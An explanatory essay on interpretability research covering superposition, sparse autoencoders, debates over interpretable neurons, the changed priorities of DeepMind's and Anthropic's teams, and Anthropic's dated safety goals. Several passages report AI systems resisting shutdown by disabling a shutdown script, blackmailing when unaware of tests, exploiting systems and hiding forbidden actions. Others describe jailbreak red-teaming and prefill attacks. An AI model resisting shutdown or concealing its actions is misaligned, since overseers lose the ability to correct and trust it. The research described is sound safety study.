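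Two neurons are enough to show how superposition could work. Their activations define a point on a plane, and the network can assign three features to three directions 120 degrees apart. The next layer reads a feature by calculating how far the point lies along that feature's direction. If only the first feature is on, at strength 1, the three readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and ReLU turns the negative ones into zero. If the first two features are both on at strength 1, their readings are only 0.5 each, so the scheme works well for features that rarely occur together. Each neuron contributes to more than one feature, so each looks polysemantic.

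Polysemantic neurons can have causes other than superposition. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes three, and the simplest is that a network's features may not line up with its neurons. If two features point along the diagonals of a plane whose axes are two neurons, both neurons respond to both features, even though there are no more features than neurons.

The explanation researchers accept affects what they work on first. If superposition is right, a network could have combined its concepts in many almost equally good ways, so a researcher learns almost nothing from knowing which concepts share a neuron. In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata rejects this view and compares such a network to a knot that researchers have to unfold before they can study anything.

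Research agendas from these years put untangling superposition first. In April 2024, Google DeepMind's interpretability team said its two main goals were to apply sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to larger models and to do more basic research on SAEs. In a 2025 review of the field's open problems, Lee Sharkey and colleagues describe splitting a network into simpler components as the first step in reverse-engineering it, though they list many flaws in SAEs. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) still gives polysemantic neurons as the first obstacle to reading a network's weights.

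### What a sparse autoencoder's score means

An SAE takes a list of activations *x* and calculates a longer list *f*, in which each number is the strength of one candidate feature. It then tries to rebuild the activations from *f*:

*f* = ReLU(*W*₁*x* + *b*₁), *x̂* = *W*₂*f* + *b*₂.

The columns of *W*₂ are the directions of the features. Researchers train the SAE to make this loss as small as possible:

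‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ(*f*₁ + *f*₂ + … + *f*ₘ).

The first part is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty that grows with the total strength of the active features, and λ sets its weight. Researchers keep every direction at length 1 because otherwise training could lower the penalty just by making the directions longer and the strengths smaller.

In a 2023 article in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, Trenton Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on a layer of 512 neurons, using 8 billion sets of activations. The SAEs ranged in size from 512 to 131,072 features. The researchers studied 4,096 features from one SAE closely and argued that the typical one was interpretable. When they rated neurons from the same layer on a scale from 0 to 14, the median score was 0, which meant that the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about what the neuron represented. This comparison made a good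 case for untangling superposition before trying to interpret a network.

A lower loss means that an SAE rebuilds the activations more accurately or uses less total feature strength, but it doesn't guarantee that the SAE has found the features the network uses. Suppose a network has perpendicular directions for "red" and "square", and both are on at strength 1. An SAE with a feature for each can rebuild this activation exactly, with a penalty of 2λ. A single "red square" feature pointing halfway between the two can also rebuild it exactly, with a penalty of about 1.41λ. If red things are often square, the SAE can lower its loss by merging two concepts that the network keeps separate.

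Reconstruction scores can also make an SAE look better than it is. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that replacing one layer's activations with the output of a leading SAE usually reduced a language model's performance to about that of one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Neel Nanda, who leads DeepMind's interpretability team, thought this seemed true but said it was hard to convert the drop in performance to computing power well.

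*Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* criticizes most studies for judging SAEs on measures like these, and says that without improvement on a useful task it isn't clear whether anyone understands models better. DeepMind's team came to a similar view of its own work. In *Negative results for SAEs on downstream tasks* (2025), Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues wrote that nobody has a list of a model's true features to check an SAE against. Both of the team's main goals in 2024 concerned SAEs, so much of that year's effort had gone into scores it could not interpret. The team recommended much less work on improving the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction.

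### DeepMind's practical test

Smith and colleagues tried SAEs on a task that is useful in its own right, detecting harmful intent in users' prompts. They expected SAEs to have an advantage. If an SAE's features match the concepts a model uses, a probe that relies on only a few of them should not depend on accidental patterns in its training examples, so it should keep working on unfamiliar prompts.

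The team trained probes on the activations of a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 chat model as it processed 4,046 prompts. They added jailbreaks, wordings meant to get a model past its safety training, to some of the harmful prompts. They made others harmless but kept the alarming text, for example by asking only how many words it contained. The final test used 3,850 prompts from other datasets, with jailbreaks and harmless requests that were not in the training data.

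An ordinary linear probe, which could use all the activations, was nearly perfect even on the unfamiliar prompts. A probe limited to one SAE feature couldn't fit its training examples. A probe with about 20 features could fit the training examples and handle new prompts of the same kinds, but it did distinctly worse than the ordinary probe on unfamiliar ones. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half of this gap. Ordinary probes also did worse on the unfamiliar prompts when they used the SAE's reconstruction of the activations, which suggests the SAE had discarded relevant information.

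Untangling the model's concepts was therefore not a prerequisite for detecting harmful intent. The model may not store harmful intent as one concept. If so, the SAE could be working as intended while the probe combines many concepts. The result would then count less against the SAE, but a developer who wants to catch dangerous requests would still be better off with the probe.

Other researchers got similar results. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* reports that SAEs sometimes beat simpler methods on individual datasets, but that adding them to a collection of simpler methods didn't consistently improve results. Smith and colleagues also cite disappointing results on steering models and making them forget information. They didn't think any one failure settled the matter, but they worried that so much work had produced so few clear successes on tasks where somebody had made a fair comparison.

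SAEs have done better when researchers don't know what to look for. In DeepMind's project, the team used them to discover that probes could tell the harmful and harmless datasets apart by incidental formatting differences, such as prompts that ended in brackets. The team removed these differences, which may have kept the ordinary probes from relying on them. SAEs also helped auditors find a hidden objective in the 2025 auditing game, though AI agents later needed an SAE trained on the incriminating documents. Even this advantage may be smaller than it looks, because *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* found that simple methods could spot poor datasets about as well.

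The DeepMind team gave SAE research a lower priority after these tests. But testing SAEs can't show whether superposition is real, because a network's features could be in superposition even if SAEs are poor at separating them.

### The claim that networks are already clean

Cammarata disputes the assumption itself in his essay, which he presents as a working hypothesis. He worked with Olah at OpenAI on the circuit that introduced superposition, and is now at Goodfire, an interpretability research company.

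In the original circuit, a car feature in InceptionV1 seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons in a later layer. Cammarata and Olah thought the network was storing the car feature in neurons that also detect other things, so that later neurons could retrieve it. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads that combination, and he knows of no second published circuit with this structure. He thinks the neuron that responded to cats and cars detects a V shape that both have, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's reporting.

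If he is right about the car, the original example of superposition in a real network no longer holds. Superposition could still exist elsewhere, so the broader case against it depends largely on his newer evidence.

He retrained InceptionV1 with changes that later designers had introduced to help deep layers learn, keeping the size and training data the same. Almost none of the last layer's neurons were easy to interpret in the original network, compared with 99–100% in the new one. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The theory of superposition predicts that a network with too few neurons will combine unrelated things. His small networks instead had neurons for broader concepts, such as one for many kinds of car, while larger ones had separate neurons for particular kinds.

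This is good evidence about InceptionV1 but weaker evidence about language models, because the last layer of an image classifier comes just before the network classifies the image into one of a fixed list of categories. One might expect neurons there to correspond to recognisable objects.

For language models, Cammarata relies mainly on preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model. The audits treat each neuron as two "poles", one for positive activations and one for negative. He estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. In a 2023 project that he started at OpenAI, about 1.7% of neurons were interpretable by the most generous measure. The two figures come from different models, tools and standards, so the difference doesn't measure how much cleaner networks have become.

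He thinks most of what still looks like tangling is "recursive generalization", in which a neuron's job branches into related ones during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the trained neuron might think its jobs were unrelated.

That explanation is plausible, but a person with enough imagination can find a connection between almost any two concepts, and the 90% depends on which connections count. Cammarata warns readers against relying on the number too heavily and says it changes with how one treats weak activations and what one counts as "one thing". A neuron for the *Titanic*, for example, responds weakly to stories about other voyages and to steam engines.

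### Objections and later tests

According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand*, Christopher Potts of Stanford University said the essay was little more than a hunch and didn't make the underlying problems any easier. Jacob Hilton of ARC wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Nanda found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the overall outlook. These first critics did not dispute the car circuit. Cammarata agreed that some readers had taken his claims too far.

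Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% could both be roughly right, because recognising what makes a neuron active is much easier than working out how thousands of neurons produce an answer together. ARC's researchers had this difficulty even with their 16-neuron network.

Potts's remark about a hunch came before Goodfire published its technical results. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal, Cammarata and two colleagues (2026) studied the neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model in which a "router" sends each token to a few small groups of neurons called experts. When they set the weakest 92.2% of expert neuron activations to zero at every step, the model's loss, a measure of how bad its predictions are, rose by only 2.9%.

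Tigges and colleagues also had AI agents write a short description of each neuron. Given a description, another model could tell with 95% accuracy whether a passage would activate the neuron, but it only had to distinguish activating passages from random ones. Distinguishing passages about Colorado from passages about Utah, for example, would have been a better test. In a harder test, the researchers switched a neuron off and replaced its strong activations with ones that a model had predicted from the description. This undid 73% of the recoverable damage. They acknowledge that some neurons are polysemantic.

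These results came from one model, so inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the first test on 23 open models. The group allowed the same 2.9% rise in loss and counted how many neurons a model needed for each token. In ordinary "dense" models, which have no router, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number:

| Model family | Parameters, smallest to largest | Neurons needed per token |
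|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

The largest Gemma 3 model needed 21.5% of its neurons, far more than the 7.8% that Goodfire kept in its model. But Goodfire's count left out one expert that handles every token, and including it raises the figure to about 18%.

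Despite the post's title, these numbers are consistent with the claim that most neurons have one role, since a model could use 286,000 neurons on a token even if each had one clear role. The numbers do support Potts's complaint, because someone would still have to explain how all those neurons work together.

The router may also make neurons look cleaner than they are. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with a simple clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. The group has not yet run this check on Goodfire's model, where the router depends much less on what the token is. *The Expert Strikes Back*, by Herbst, Wermter and Lee, found expert neurons consistently less polysemantic than neurons in dense models, but Cammarata's audits found the two kinds roughly similar.

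The best independent support comes from Shone and Dunlap (2026), two researchers at Anthropic, one of them in its fellowship programme. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* examines what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. For example, one neuron in a Llama model is active for two seemingly unrelated subjects, the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the Gospel of John, but it adds "John" in both cases. They found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They used the Jacobian lens to read what neurons add, and it did poorly in an outside test on GPT-2, so it would be useful to replicate the result with another method.

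*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* also tested neurons on practical tasks. Neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword searches did, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering models with neurons worked about as well as steering them with trained methods, and neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. SAEs have a similar record, but neurons need no extra training.

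The evidence for using neurons as units of explanation is mixed. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that, in the 2012 image-recognition network AlexNet, neurons gave less complete and less understandable explanations than the directions along which the activations vary most. AlexNet is older than InceptionV1, so this may only confirm that neurons in older designs are hard to interpret.

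### What follows for the order of work

If Cammarata is right, researchers can drop the node for untangling and start directly on level 1. Replying to Africa's (2026) summary of the essay in *David Africa's Shortform*, one reader pointed out that researchers could trace circuits in the network itself instead of first training a substitute for it. Some of the work on SAEs would then have been done only because of a false prerequisite. According to Africa's summary, the essay also reports that SAEs mostly found copies of neurons that were already there.

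Even with clean neurons, the other prerequisites in the tree would still apply. If 3% of the neurons that the largest Gemma 3 model needs for a single token were not understood, more than 8,000 neurons would be unexplained. Level 4 requires assurance that nothing dangerous is present anywhere in the model, which clean neurons alone don't provide.

If he is wrong, most neurons only appear to have one function because researchers ignore weak activations or accept far-fetched connections. A full explanation of a network would then require untangling. SAEs might still be the wrong tool, because they assume that a direction stands for the same concept at every strength, and that assumption can fail. *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) describes one steering vector, trained to make a model do four different tasks at four different strengths. Hewitt had to search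 for such a vector, so the result doesn't show that models normally work that way. Probes and steering would remain useful in any case, since they worked before anyone had untangled anything.

He could also be right about only some parts of a network. In a transformer, the neurons in question sit in MLP layers, which read from and add to the residual stream, a running list of numbers passed from layer to layer. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that models overlap features in the stream but not in the neurons, because compression is much more necessary in the stream and overlap everywhere would create too much noise. Turner and colleagues give a related reason for caution. Even with a perfect set of features, the connections between them would have to pass through the stream, so some large weights would link unrelated features.

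This partial version fits the evidence best so far, because nearly all the good results from language models concern MLP neurons. If it is right, untangling is a prerequisite for tracing how information moves through the residual stream, but not for finding out what a neuron does. Dan Balsam, Goodfire's technology chief, expects something similar. He predicts in The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico* that researchers will use different tools for MLPs, attention and the residual stream.

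### Experiments that could settle it

The two explanations predict different results when the same language model is trained several times from different random starting points. If networks combine concepts almost arbitrarily, a neuron that responds mainly to "Colorado" should have different secondary concepts in each run. If the secondary concepts develop from the main one, related concepts should keep recurring. Superposition could also produce some repeated pairs, because concepts that rarely occur together are the safest to combine, so raters would have to judge whether the concepts in each pair are related without knowing which pairs came from the same neuron. Including random pairs would show how often raters see connections that aren't there.

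inneratom-ai plans a labelling study of the 90% claim, which could use such a check. It should cover weak activations and dense models as well as the cases where neurons already look good. Outsiders can't run it on the leading companies' models, and testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, notes that nobody outside knows whether these methods work on designs the companies keep private.

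Planners need a different experiment, because neurons could be tangled without untangling being necessary. Several teams could audit the same set of models, only some of which have planted behaviours. One group of teams would work only with neurons, another with SAEs, and a third with probes and ordinary prompting, all with the same hours and computing power. If the teams with SAEs found no more of the planted behaviours than the other teams and raised as many false alarms, untangling with SAEs would not be a prerequisite for auditing, whether or not the superposition hypothesis is true.

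## Why two leading interpretability teams changed their priorities

Interpretability teams have had to choose their projects without the results of an experiment like that one. Two leading teams have publicly explained how they now choose, Google DeepMind's in December 2025 and Anthropic's in December 2026. Both had by then stopped trying to understand neural networks completely. People who change their priorities can report things that don't appear in a diagram, such as which result changed their minds, but they are also defending a decision they have already made.

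### DeepMind's reasons

Neel Nanda and seven colleagues published *A pragmatic vision for interpretability* on 1 December 2025. They had aimed to reverse-engineer trained networks, working out the whole method a network uses from the numbers inside it. They had hoped this would eventually make AI safer, but in practice they had concentrated on getting closer to a general understanding.

One reason for the change was slow progress. Sparse autoencoders still reconstructed activations with persistent errors. When researchers switch off one part of a network to see what it does, other parts may compensate and make the experiment unreliable. Newer models solve long problems by choosing words partly at random and using outside tools, which makes their behaviour much harder to trace than a single prediction.

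The other reason was that models had become more interesting to study. Researchers had theorised for years about models that behave differently when they recognise a test, but had seen almost no examples before 2025. By the end of that year they could study this behaviour in a commercial product. Researchers had used steering to make Claude Sonnet 4.5 less aware of tests, even though nobody understood much of the model, and the DeepMind team concluded that useful safety work didn't require reverse-engineering a model almost completely.

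That conclusion matters more for dependency trees than the slow progress does because, if it is right, a prerequisite can't be met. The team thinks networks have some clear structure, which explains the main influences on their behaviour, and a long tail of messy rules of thumb, which it is willing to leave unexplained. Someone who wants to know why a model did a particular thing can often ignore the tail, but a developer who wants assurance that the model contains nothing dangerous can't, because the danger could be there. Nanda accepts this limit. He told Wiblin in July 2025 that people shouldn't expect such certainty from interpretability or any other area of safety research, and that finding deceptive AI with medium reliability would still be incredibly helpful.

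### How the team now chooses projects

A researcher first explains how the work could help artificial general intelligence (AGI, or AI that can do most of what people can) turn out well. The researcher then picks a stepping-stone goal, which the team calls a North Star, and looks for a proxy task on today's models. The researcher checks the proxy by asking whether success on it would be evidence of progress toward the North Star.

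Helena Casademunt and Caden Juang did one such project under the team's supervision. They wanted developers to have more control over what a model learns from further training. Training data sometimes contains misleading cues that nobody can realistically remove, such as hints that the model is in training. Their stepping-stone goal was to control training despite such cues. Their proxy task was to stop a model from learning a cue that appeared in every example, without changing the data. After several methods failed, they succeeded by deleting the directions in the model's activations that corresponded to the unwanted concepts.

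The team tries the simplest methods first, including prompting, steering, probes and reading a model's written reasoning, and develops new ones only if those fail. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro seemed to resist shutdown. It was solving maths problems when it learned that the computer would shut it down before it finished, and it sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even after researchers had asked it to allow the shutdown. The researchers read its reasoning and suspected that it was confused about which instruction mattered more. When they told it that shutdown took absolute precedence, it always complied, and they ended the project without examining the model's internals.

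The research group Palisade later found that some of OpenAI's coding models occasionally resisted shutdown even with this instruction. The DeepMind team had explained Gemini's behaviour, but that explanation may not apply to other models that resist shutdown.

Researchers can also start from curiosity. They choose a setting that is likely to matter for future systems and explore it for a fixed period. The team aims for two weeks and recommends pausing every few days to ask whether the work has turned up anything interesting. When time runs out, the researchers look for a proxy task that would confirm what they think they have found, and ideally talk to someone outside the project. If they can't find a proxy task, they can extend the period once or move on.

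Constantin Venhoff and Ivan Arcuschin worked this way when they compared a reasoning model with the base model it was trained from. The largest differences came at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait", where the reasoning model goes back over earlier steps. They guessed that the base model could already backtrack but didn't do it at the right times. To test this, they had the base model write the answers and used the reasoning model only to determine when to backtrack. This recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance.

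### One link and a measurement

The researcher still backchains, reasoning from a good outcome to something to do now. But the procedure replaces a long chain of prerequisites with a single link from a proxy task to a stepping-stone goal, plus a way to measure success on the task. A team can find out within weeks whether it is succeeding, whereas nobody has finished the first of Hubinger's eight levels.

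This approach depends heavily on the proxy task tracking the goal. The team warns about Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less useful once people aim for it. For example, a lie detector that works only when a model writes something like "I should lie now" would do very well on a test made of such cases, but would miss a model that plans its deception more carefully. The team wants researchers to keep trying to break their own results, and to change the proxy task if it stops tracking the goal.

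Steering experiments on Claude Sonnet 4.5 show how easily researchers could spoil a measure by optimising for it. Many steering vectors stopped the model from mentioning that it was in a test but did not lead it to blackmail anyone. If Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic had chosen whichever vector produced the most blackmail, the blackmail rate would have been poor evidence of how the model behaves when it doesn't suspect a test. The team could safely optimise for lower awareness, but not for the rate of misbehaviour it was trying to measure.

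Methods that work on today's models may also fail on future ones. One commenter on *A pragmatic vision for interpretability* discussed prefill attacks, in which researchers write the first words of a model's answer, such as "My secret plan is", and let the model continue. These attacks work well for exposing secrets now, but the commenter expected smarter models to recognise them. A proxy task on a current model could then favour a method that will soon stop working. The commenter suggested teaching a model about prefill attacks and testing the method on that model. A co-author of the post replied that they preferred to use real models wherever these are a good stand-in, because they are more realistic.

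The team thinks some problems have no good proxy yet. One is detecting deception in models that reason in lists of numbers instead of words. The team considers this extremely important but recommends waiting until researchers know more about what such models will look like. Waiting may be sensible for a small team, but it is risky as a rule for the whole field because some work, such as the tests on Bowman's checklist, needs an early start.

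### Anthropic's turn toward current problems

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compared the goal of interpretability to a highly accurate MRI scan that would fully reveal how a model works. He thought several breakthroughs had put researchers on the right track to reach that goal before AI became overwhelmingly powerful.

On 3 December, Lindsey (2026) announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team had shifted substantially over the past year toward research likely to help with safety either immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Before that, the team had mainly tried to break networks into interpretable components and explain how these work together to produce behaviour. DeepMind's team has a longer timeline and wants its work to prove useful within about 10 years, although it especially values results within two to five.

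Lindsey's reasons mostly concern changes in AI models. Developers have relied on models' written reasoning to catch problems, and Nanda had already warned Wiblin that this approach was fragile. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. As models reason more without writing it out, developers have more need for tools that examine activations directly.

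Claude and other AI systems have also carried out cyber exploits against real people and systems, and tried to cover up forbidden actions. People investigating these incidents want to know what the model was thinking when it acted and what in its situation led it to act. Interpretability researchers can help answer both questions, and Lindsey's colleagues have recently put a lot of work into such investigations.

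The team's new priorities are to detect misalignment that a model doesn't express and to find the causes of unwanted behaviour. It still does some basic science on how models think and on generalisation, meaning how training in some situations affects behaviour in others. The research on generalisation is also practical, because developers want to predict how training will affect a model's alignment.

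Anthropic has continued to improve its tools too. In *Circuits Updates*, Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) presented a new kind of sparse autoencoder in June, and Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) described a better version of the Jacobian lens in October. The original lens gives equal weight to every position in the texts it averages over, although some add mostly noise. The new version sorts activations into groups, makes a separate calculation for each, and largely discards the groups that give poor readings. Both projects came from Anthropic's fellowship programme, so they don't show how the permanent staff divide their time.

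The two teams moved in a similar direction for partly different reasons. DeepMind's team considers full understanding far out of reach and unnecessary for its purposes. Lindsey emphasises urgent safety work, which would be a good reason to change priorities even if full understanding eventually proved necessary.

### The case for more ambitious research

Some researchers defended the older approach. David Bau, who had commented on a draft of the DeepMind post, replied with the essay *In Defense of Curiosity*. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* appeared on LessWrong four days after the DeepMind post.

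The main critic in the comments on *A pragmatic vision for interpretability* was Richard Ngo, the alignment researcher who had asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin predicting how their theories would be useful. He expected that asking researchers to explain how their work will help, or to produce results within 10 years, would steer them away from important discoveries, which often come from open-ended curiosity. He also distinguished engineering approaches to alignment from scientific ones, which could reveal something fundamental about intelligence and let people know in advance that a solution will work. He thought ambitious interpretability had aimed at science, while pragmatic interpretability aimed at engineering and might mostly produce evidence to persuade politicians and company leaders.

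Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind answered that the vast majority of progress is incremental. He thought that methods such as monitoring a model's written reasoning could prevent a catastrophe, even if nobody could know beforehand that they would be enough. He added that what Ngo calls "engineering" includes a lot of what most people call science. The team says Shah was right about many of its points well before it was, so he was not a neutral judge.

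Their disagreement narrowed as they went on. Ngo accepted that engineering might reduce risk, but thought this would require luck and could also do harm. He saw interpretability as one of only two areas of AI safety that seemed robustly good. Shah agreed that any project could backfire, but expected incremental work as a whole to reduce risk substantially. Neither proposed a way to measure the effect on risk. Another commenter doubted that following curiosity was safe either, because it had driven much of the AI progress that now worries people.

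DeepMind's team concedes quite a lot to Ngo. Its members disagree about how much curiosity-driven research to do, but they think some of the field should do it. They argue only that an additional researcher should probably be more pragmatic, because many researchers already prefer basic science. But they find it hard to tell whether full reverse-engineering is overcrowded, which weakens their argument for moving people out of it.

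Lindsey's own group has produced some of the best evidence for looser exploration. One of its projects, led by Christina Lu, began with the question of what the "Assistant", the character that a chatbot plays, is. The researchers spent a month or two trying things without a clear goal before they found a direction in the activations that seemed to represent the character. They needed that direction before they had something to measure, such as whether strengthening it makes a model harder to jailbreak. They might have found nothing if they had looked for a proxy task from the start. DeepMind's team thinks the group can work this way because it has early access to new models, where there is plenty to discover, and unusually good judgement about what to pursue, neither of which most researchers can count on.

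Judging interpretability by practical results could also lead researchers to neglect understanding how models work. Looking inside a model takes a lot of resources, and on a practical task it has to compete with methods that take far fewer, such as prompting. If researchers keep only the methods that perform best, they may drop work that taught them how a model functions but did not improve a score. A method can also perform well without explaining much. Natural language autoencoders helped Fraser-Taliente and colleagues audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, but the autoencoders don't show which part of an activation led to which statement.

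The DeepMind team answers that a proxy task can test understanding directly. For example, some of its members had claimed that a single direction in a model's activations controls whether it refuses a request. If so, removing that direction should make the model comply with harmful requests, which researchers can check. This is a good answer for theories that soon lead to a prediction, but it helps less with those that need five years of work before anybody can test them, the kind Ngo worries about losing.

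Newer evidence also favours ambitious reverse-engineering. DeepMind's team listed superposition among the obstacles, but in October 2026 Cammarata argued that it had never been the problem people thought. He had long been pessimistic about understanding networks in detail, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand*. If his new view is right, the DeepMind team lost confidence in reverse-engineering not long before it began to look easier. Anthropic announced its new priorities less than two months after his essay, but it had been changing them for a year, so the announcement shouldn't be read as a judgement on his claims.

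### Whether a plan steered either team

DeepMind's team writes about the "critical path" to a good outcome but doesn't mention a dependency tree or roadmap as either a help or a mistake. It attributes its change of mind to experiments, the behaviour of new models, and years of conversations with other researchers. Lindsey attributes Anthropic's change to recent developments in AI.

Nanda came closest to complaining about a plan in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk given the day after the DeepMind post. He said that the field had become "anchored on some narrow theories of change", such as reverse-engineering a model completely to be sure that it contains no deception. This is close to what Hubinger wanted from the upper levels of his tree, but Nanda didn't mention the tree, and plenty of researchers had the same hope. A shared, mostly unwritten plan seems more likely to have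 misled people than a published diagram. An unwritten plan is also harder to correct, because nobody has marked its doubtful steps.

Nanda's team wrote its post about the change well after the fact. Wiblin reported in 2025 that Nanda considered the most ambitious vision of interpretability probably dead, and the two had recorded their interview more than four months before the post appeared. The team also says that the strongest argument for the new approach is now that it seems to have an impact, which they could hardly have known before trying it. It is therefore hard to tell which reasons changed their minds and which they found later. They were also trying to recruit other researchers. They deny having changed course to prove themselves useful to Google, but outsiders cannot check this.

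Lindsey also has a stake in Anthropic's decision. He leads its "psych team", which investigates how language models think, according to *AI "psychology," with Jack Lindsey* (2026), a podcast with his father. So the wider team has moved toward the kind of work his group was already doing.

The two teams did not reach their conclusions independently, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from two groups with no contact. Lindsey and several other Anthropic researchers commented on drafts of the DeepMind post, and the post's main example was work by Lindsey's team on Sonnet 4.5. Members of both teams had also contributed to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025).

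Records made before a decision are more reliable than explanations written after it. DeepMind's team published disappointing results with sparse autoencoders earlier in 2025 and recommended less work on them at the time, so it is credible that those results changed its priorities. For Anthropic, the most useful records would be internal, such as how many people worked on full understanding each quarter and what they expected to achieve by when.

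## Safety goals with dates and whether they were met

When a safety goal is public and has a date, outsiders can later check whether it was met. Anthropic has kept a list of such goals since February 2026. Two older aims, one from Anthropic's chief executive and one from OpenAI, are harder to assess.

### Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap

Anthropic introduced its Frontier Safety Roadmap with version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. Earlier versions of the policy had implied that the company would pause development if it couldn't put the necessary protections in place. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic dropped this commitment because it expected less responsible competitors to take the lead if it paused. It added the roadmap partly to compensate. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version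 3.4* (2026) describes the roadmap's contents as ambitious but achievable public goals rather than hard commitments.

Anthropic (2026) hopes that publishing the goals will push departments with different managers to work together on them, and that other AI developers will publish their own. The timing also depends on Anthropic's forecast that its AI could automate or greatly speed up the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027. It expects to have met most of the goals by then.

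The first version, dated 19 February 2026, had eight goals. Anthropic has since closed five of them, along with two more that it set in April. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) preserves the original wording, from which this table is condensed:

| Goal | Target date | Stated confidence | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write an internal report on retaining customers' data | 1 April 2026 | high | finished 29 March |
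| Begin one to three ambitious security projects | 1 April 2026 | high | logged as done 2 April |
| Publish proposals for policymakers | 1 July 2026 | none given | logged as done 8 July |
| Uphold Claude's Constitution | 1 October 2026 | high for some parts, moderate for others | partly done, retired 19 October |
| Find jailbreaks as well as outsiders do | 1 January 2027 | moderate | done 6 October |
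| Plan an extremely secure research environment (set in April) | 15 May 2026, later 30 September | none given | "broadly achieved" by 30 September |
| Build a prototype that verifies which model produced an output (set in April) | 30 September 2026 | none given | done by 30 September |

Three of the original goals are still open. By 1 January 2027, Anthropic wants a system that can investigate cyber attacks with little or no human help, and central records of its AI development that an AI can search for threats. By 1 July 2027, it wants to have made a "strong majority" of the security improvements on a list. In October it added two policy goals. One is a proposal, due on 15 December 2026, for giving independent evaluators deeper access to AI companies. The other, due a month later, is to publish a proposal on the pace of AI development or explain why it decided not to.

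Anthropic met most of the dates that have passed, or came within about a week. The log gives only the day Anthropic declared the policy proposals goal complete, so it may have published the proposals on time. The one long delay was to the secure research environment. Ten days before that goal was due, Anthropic postponed the deadline by four and a half months and put the resources into general security improvements, which it expected to make more difference to safety. The main text of the May version gave the new date as 15 September by mistake, and Anthropic corrected it in July.

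Anthropic may have learned from that project. In May, it doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years, but by October it had built prototypes and planned to run some of its AI systems in isolated environments soon. The project also covered physical security, which Anthropic had not given much attention.

The report on customers' data is the best evidence that the roadmap changed what people worked on, because Anthropic based a major project partly on its findings. But the company decided not to set a public date for that project, saying that other internal processes would keep it moving.

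### The red-teaming goal in full

Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses before somebody else does. Anthropic uses classifiers, separate AI programs that screen for dangerous content, to stop people from getting help with chemical and biological weapons. It also runs a bug bounty, which pays outsiders who find jailbreaks that get past these classifiers.

On 19 February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of developing an internal method that could find jailbreaks at least as well as all the bounty participants combined. To judge this, it would report whether its own findings were "more substantial in aggregate" than theirs. The company had a technical approach in mind but only moderate confidence, because progress on this research problem might be hard to predict.

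Anthropic built an automated system and compared it with bounties that ran between 20 April and 11 September. The comparison paired each of eight questions with three generations of classifiers. The system beat the best human submission in 23 of the 24 pairs and matched it in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties took weeks to months. Anthropic declared the goal complete on 6 October, nearly three months early.

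This is a strong result on a measure chosen in advance, but the goal covered chemical and biological weapons, and the published comparison covers only biological ones. A crowd may also find many different jailbreaks for one question, and Anthropic reports only how its system did against the best. Anthropic doesn't explain in the log how it scored the submissions or whether the system had access that outsiders lacked. It plans to publish more details, which could answer these questions.

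### The goal that Anthropic retired

Claude's Constitution sets out the principles Anthropic wants its models to follow. The company aimed to keep the public version current, check training data against it, and examine each important new model for behaviour that conflicts with it. These examinations would use interpretability and include tests on deliberately misaligned models.

Anthropic did much of this. It kept the Constitution public, and all its recent system cards (the reports that accompany new models) include evidence from interpretability. It tested its methods on misaligned models, but less extensively than planned. It stopped routine checks of the training data because they found nothing that its existing reviews had missed, and a later check of a sample found nothing either.

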